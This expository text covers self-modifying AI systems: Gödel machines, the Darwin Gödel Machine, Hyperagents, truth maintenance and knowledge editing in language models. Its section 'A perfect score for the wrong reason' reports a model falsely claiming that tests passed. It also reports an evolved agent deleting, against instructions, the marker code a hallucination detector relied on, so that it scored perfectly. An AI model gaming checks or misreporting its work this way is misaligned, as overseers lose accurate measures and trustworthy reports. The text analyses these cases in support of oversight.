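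This reply works better for suspicious text than for harmless text. A harmless chain of thought is good evidence of harmless reasoning only if the model couldn't have done the harmful reasoning without writing it down. As models do more without writing, fewer tasks meet that condition. A chain of thought that mentions only missed payments doesn't show that the bank's model ignored postcodes, because taking a postcode into account requires hardly any steps.

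An inspector can test whether the written steps affect the answer by changing them. If a model writes that a patient weighs 60 kilograms and needs 2 milligrams per kilogram, she can change the 60 to 70 and let the model continue. If the dose rises from 120 to 140 milligrams, the model is using the written weight. If it stays at 120, the written calculation may not determine the dose. Neither result shows whether something unwritten also affected the dose.

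For part of a task, a developer can ensure that the written calculation produces the answer by having an ordinary program compute the dose from the written weight and rate. Similarly, VIPER's decision tree plays the game once it has replaced the network. But the model that wrote the dose calculation could still have chosen the rate of 2 milligrams per kilogram for a reason it didn't write down.

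## What a system must know about itself to modify itself

Suppose the rate in the dose calculation is wrong and the hospital wants its system to correct itself. The system could use a description of its own program and of how the drug acts to prove that a different rate would be better. It could try several rates on simulated patients and keep the one that works best. Or, if it stores the rate as a statement, it could change the statement and then whatever depends on it. How much a system must know about itself depends on the method, and it doesn't always need a description of its own rules. The kitchen robot changed its habit using only a record of past events.

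### Proving that a change helps

The most demanding method is the *Gödel machine*, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it in *Gödel Machines* (2003) after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves.

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a learning program for a robot, and a *proof searcher*. It also has a set of axioms, which are statements it takes as true. Besides the usual rules of arithmetic and probability, these describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what its starting program is, what it can assume about its surroundings, which events count as rewards, and what it should maximise. The machine then works as follows:

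1. The problem solver deals with the world in the usual way.
2. Meanwhile, the proof searcher runs many short programs that try to build proofs from the axioms.
3. One of these programs proposes a rewrite of the machine's software.
4. If it also proves that switching to the rewrite would lead to more reward than not switching, the machine runs the rewrite.

The machine has to prove that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present program)

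where u is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The right side includes the value of any better rewrites that the present program would find later. Suppose a rewrite would bring the total to 105, but another day of searching would lead to one that brings it to 120, even after allowing for the lost day. The right side is then 120, so the inequality is false and a machine with sound axioms can't prove it. The machine goes on searching. It doesn't always have to calculate the two totals, either. If a rewrite doubles the speed of a frequently used routine and takes a moment to install, a proof can show that switching is better without working out by how much.

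A program that contains a complete description of itself may sound impossible, because the description would have to include itself. This instruction shows how to do it:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write it out again in full. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains that programs that print their own text have the same two parts, a template and instructions for filling the template with itself.

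The description also has to stay up to date as the machine runs, so Schmidhuber's design can read part of its memory and add the contents to its proof as a statement about a particular moment. It can't do this for everything. For example, a counter that advances with every instruction changes while the machine reads it, but the machine can sometimes work out the value by analysing its code.

A Gödel machine needs a declarative counterpart that is exact, complete and usable by the machine itself. It may not need one forever. Schmidhuber notes that if repeating one simple action as fast as possible brought the greatest reward, the machine might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

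### Why the proofs are hard to find

The proof searcher gives shorter programs a larger share of its time, and a program of 100 bits gets only about one step in 2^100, or roughly 10^30. Schmidhuber proves that this slowdown factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the proof, but it already makes the initial search hopelessly slow. He expects the machine to speed up its own searcher, but the original searcher has to find the first improvement.

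We also lack the axioms for most changes we care about. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) considers giving a language model that writes software an extra tool for running tests. Even a tool that seems helpful may suit one setup and confuse the model in another, depending on how developers trained it. To prove that the tool would help, a machine would need true statements about how the model will respond to it. These statements would be a declarative counterpart to some of the model's compiled knowledge, and nobody knows how to produce one.

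Some obstacles come from logic. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose benefit it can't prove. Replacing the proof searcher is especially difficult. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system can't prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. The machine therefore can't justify a new searcher just on the grounds that the searcher will make only changes it has proved to be good. The machine could still prove something narrower, such as that the new searcher produces exactly the same proofs in half the time.

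In a 2013 interview with MIRI, an AI safety institute, published as *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Steunebrink described building an actual Gödel machine as work in progress. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that no version was feasible until powerful language models arrived, and that later systems replaced the proof that a change is beneficial with tests. Those systems use the Gödel machine's name and also edit themselves, but they lack its guarantee that each change is an improvement.

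Schmidhuber's earlier *success-story algorithm* works by trial and error. It lets a learner modify itself, checks from time to time whether reward has been arriving faster since each change, and undoes the changes that fail this check. It must record what each change replaced, but not why any change helped. Schmidhuber regarded it as much weaker in theory than the Gödel machine, but it had solved a complex task, which the Gödel machine had not.

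### Keeping what scores better

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* of Zhang, Hu and colleagues works on a coding agent, which is a language model together with ordinary code that gives it tools and directs its work. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent from an archive, which at first contains only one. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes the feature into a copy of its code.
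3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in software projects, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the changes were simple. For example, the original agent could edit a file only by replacing all of it, while a later one could replace a single passage. Twice, an ancestor of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than its parent, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

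The language model's weights stayed the same throughout, and nothing in the system examined them. When the researchers replaced the model with a newer one, the original code solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%. The improvement was therefore largely in the code, which a person can read.

The agent reads its own code to find something worth changing, so it uses a declarative counterpart to that code. The code is a retained source, because the interpreter runs the same text that the agent edits. The agent doesn't need to know why a change works, because the system selects agents by their scores. Readable code isn't always necessary either. AlphaZero improved without any statement of what its weights contained, though people designed its learning procedure and it couldn't change that procedure.

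Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that systems of this kind will eventually reach a limit. They prove, for finite and self-contained programs, that a program which can deliberately turn itself into any other program must contain a complete description of itself. An agent that rewrites its code but not its language model doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no usable description of the model. They also conjecture that only a system with a complete description can keep improving itself indefinitely without human help. The proof concerns which changes a program can make, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee that they will be improvements. It also allows for large gains from partial self-modification, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

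The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the handwritten procedure that tells each agent what to look for in its logs. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the corresponding procedure editable. They tested the new system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and its median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The first agent scored 0 only because its answers were in the wrong format, so the 0.63 scored by an existing reviewing program is a fairer comparison. When the researchers kept the procedure fixed, the median stayed at 0. Among other changes, the system gave itself a memory that lasts from one round to the next and a way of tracking its own performance. It therefore began without declarative records of its own work but came to keep them.

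The language model and the tests stayed fixed in these experiments too, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues don't claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes other successors that vary the same method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates how promising a whole family of agents is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

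### A perfect score for the wrong reason

A system that keeps whatever scores best depends on the quality of its test. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the run, but 30.7% on the full set. Part of this difference is probably luck, because the top scorer among dozens of agents is likely to be one that happened to suit those 50 tasks. A larger test corrects this kind of error.

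Another experiment failed in a way that a larger test of the same kind wouldn't have corrected. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes wrote that it had run a program and that all the tests had passed, although it had run nothing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to fix this. They made the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool, and the agent lost points.

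One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by improving the records and removing invented results. Another scored 2.0 after only two changes because it had deleted the code that added the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but it no longer had any markers to imitate, so the detector found nothing.

The score didn't reveal this, but anyone reading the code can see that the lines which added the markers are gone. The agent could raise its score without a declarative counterpart, but the researchers needed one to discover that the score was worthless. They had hidden the detector from the agent, and report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when it was visible. Limiting the information that a system has about its test may therefore make self-modification by trial safer, but its supervisors need to know more about the system.

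### Changing one statement and what follows from it

Trial and error is a wasteful way to correct a single fact. If a museum moves an object to another city, a system that stores facts as statements can replace the old location. Finding everything it had concluded from the old location is harder.

A *truth maintenance system* keeps a record of which beliefs rest on which. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, describes how a program can use such records to update its beliefs when someone withdraws an assumption. Suppose a program holds these:

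1. The Rosetta Stone is in London.
2. London is in the United Kingdom.
3. The stone is in the United Kingdom (from 1 and 2).
4. Someone who lives in Cairo has to go abroad to see it (from 3, and because Cairo is in Egypt).
5. One of the stone's inscriptions is in Greek.

Suppose the British Museum returns the stone and it goes on display in Cairo. When the user withdraws statement 1, the program follows the records to statement 3, withdraws it, and then withdraws statement 4. It keeps statement 5, whose support hasn't changed. It can then use its ordinary rules to conclude from the new location that the stone is in Egypt.

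Companion's provenance records do something similar for facts from outside sources. Doyle's records cover the steps of the program's own reasoning, so they also help when two beliefs conflict. Suppose a program plans a trip by choosing a museum, then one of ten hotels, then one of ten restaurants, and finds that the museum is closed that day. A program that always revises its latest choice first could try all 100 combinations of hotel and restaurant before changing the museum. A program with Doyle's records can trace the conflict to the choice of museum and change it immediately.

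For this, the program needs both the facts and the reasons that connect them, as did the maintainer who wanted to replace lime with lye. The records cover only the reasoning that somebody arranged to record, so a separate fast routine that gives directions to the stone could drift as Winograd's quick test for "pay" did.

### Changing a fact in a network

A language model also contains facts about the Rosetta Stone, but it has no list of them and no record of which facts follow from others. In 2022, Meng and colleagues published a method for changing one fact by calculating a small adjustment to the weights of one layer. They treated the layer as a memory that takes a pattern representing a subject and returns information about that subject.

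In a simplified version, let k be the pattern for the Rosetta Stone and v the output that makes the model answer "Cairo" when asked which city the stone is in. The adjustment changes the layer's output for any pattern x by

(k · x ÷ k · k) × (v − old output for k)

For the stone, x is k, so the fraction is 1 and the layer now produces v. Suppose the pattern for the Parthenon sculptures, which are also in the British Museum, overlaps with k enough to make the fraction 0.6. The layer's output for them then moves by 60% of the same correction, and the model may start to place them in Cairo too. The full method reduces this interference by accounting for which patterns are common, but can't eliminate it.

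The model may also keep old answers that should change. The researchers chose v to produce the right city, but nothing in the formula makes the model output "Egypt" when asked for the country, or infer that a resident of Cairo can now see the stone without going abroad.

Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested for these failures. They edited one fact at a time and asked the model about other facts that should change as a result. The leading editing methods often failed to produce consistent changes. The best results came from leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the model's input. This suggests that the models could often infer the consequences of a fact given in their input, even when they couldn't after an edit to their weights. The test covered only a small share of the possible consequences, and none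 more than two steps from the edited fact.

*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations among the network's internal patterns, as with the sculptures. If so, an edit spreads to whatever the network represents similarly, whereas a change in Doyle's program spreads along recorded reasons. We can't predict an edit's effects from which facts seem related to us.

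Researchers were still working on this problem in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* appeared. It cites ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. Those rules are statements outside the network, so they supply some of the missing dependencies in declarative form.

### Lessons in text and lessons in weights

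An agent can store what it learns as text or code instead of changing its weights. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, keeps programs that have worked, such as one for making a tool, and calls them from later programs. Agentic Context Engineering, a method from 2025, keeps a list of written lessons for a language model to read. It revises individual entries because useful details can disappear when the model rewrites the whole list. SEAL, also from 2025, puts the lessons into the weights. The model writes its own training material, trains on it, and learns from the results to write better material.

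Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has to learn that a manager must approve refunds over £500. If the agent keeps its lessons in a text store, somebody can add one line that applies from the next customer onward. But the line takes up space in the model's input, and the agent has to retrieve it at the right moment. The agent may also ignore or misread the line, since how it interprets text depends on its weights. If the lesson is in the weights, the agent doesn't need to look anything up, and may apply it more readily to cases the line didn't mention.

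Developers have tested these methods on such different tasks that their published results don't show which form performs better overall. For single facts, text performed better in Cohen and colleagues' results. Weights have a clear advantage for skills that are hard to put into words, such as AlphaZero's chess. Developers are still building both kinds of system. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, SkillRL accumulates a library of reusable skills, while GENOME evolves small sets of additional weights.

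Text is much easier to correct than weights. Suppose the shop's agent has learned 100 lessons and the 37th turns out to be wrong. In a text store, a manager can delete that line. If the lessons are in the weights, the developers may have to go back to a copy saved before the 37th lesson and repeat the 63 that came after it. If they didn't save a copy, they can try to train the lesson away, but this may change other things too. Additional weights like GENOME's are a partial exception, because developers can keep them separate from the original network and remove them all at once, even though nobody can read them. Undoing a change therefore requires a saved copy, but the knowledge doesn't have to be in declarative form.

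A change to a written rule is easier to review than a change made by training. A manager can read the line about refunds and see that it should say £50. She can also read the training material that a model wrote for itself, but it only shows what the model practised. To find out what the model learned, she would have to test the updated version, and she might not think to ask about a refund made in three payments of £200.

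A bad lesson can do damage in either form. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite evidence that a language model that criticises and revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds, and often does worse without external feedback on whether it was right. When successive models are trained on text generated by earlier ones, they can also lose variety and accuracy. Both kinds of system therefore need an outside check on what they learn.

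### When a test is enough

For many changes, a system needs only a test, and nobody has to state what it has learned before it can improve. If a coding agent works in isolation, its developers can check its output with tests that it can't alter, and restore the previous version if the new one is worse. A chess program gets a clear result from every game, and a bad change does no harm beyond lost games.

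Rare faults are harder to catch by testing, so the designers of the digitalis program need to be able to examine its rules. If a change makes a dosing program give a dangerous dose to one patient in 1,000, a test on 200 randomly chosen simulated patients has about an 82% chance of missing the fault.

A counterpart is also necessary when other knowledge must change along with the part the system edits, as with the stone's location. A test can show that the system now answers "Cairo", but finding the other answers that should change requires a list of dependencies or a good idea of what to ask. If a system can affect how its own performance is measured, a person or another program must also be able to read its changes, because the score may no longer reflect that performance.

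These counterparts can be partial. The dosing program could learn its rates by trial while a separate routine, which the program can't modify, blocks any dose above a stated maximum, just as the lift learns where to wait while its door circuit stays fixed. The designers would still have to choose the right maximum, and the routine wouldn't protect a patient who needs more of the drug than the program gives.
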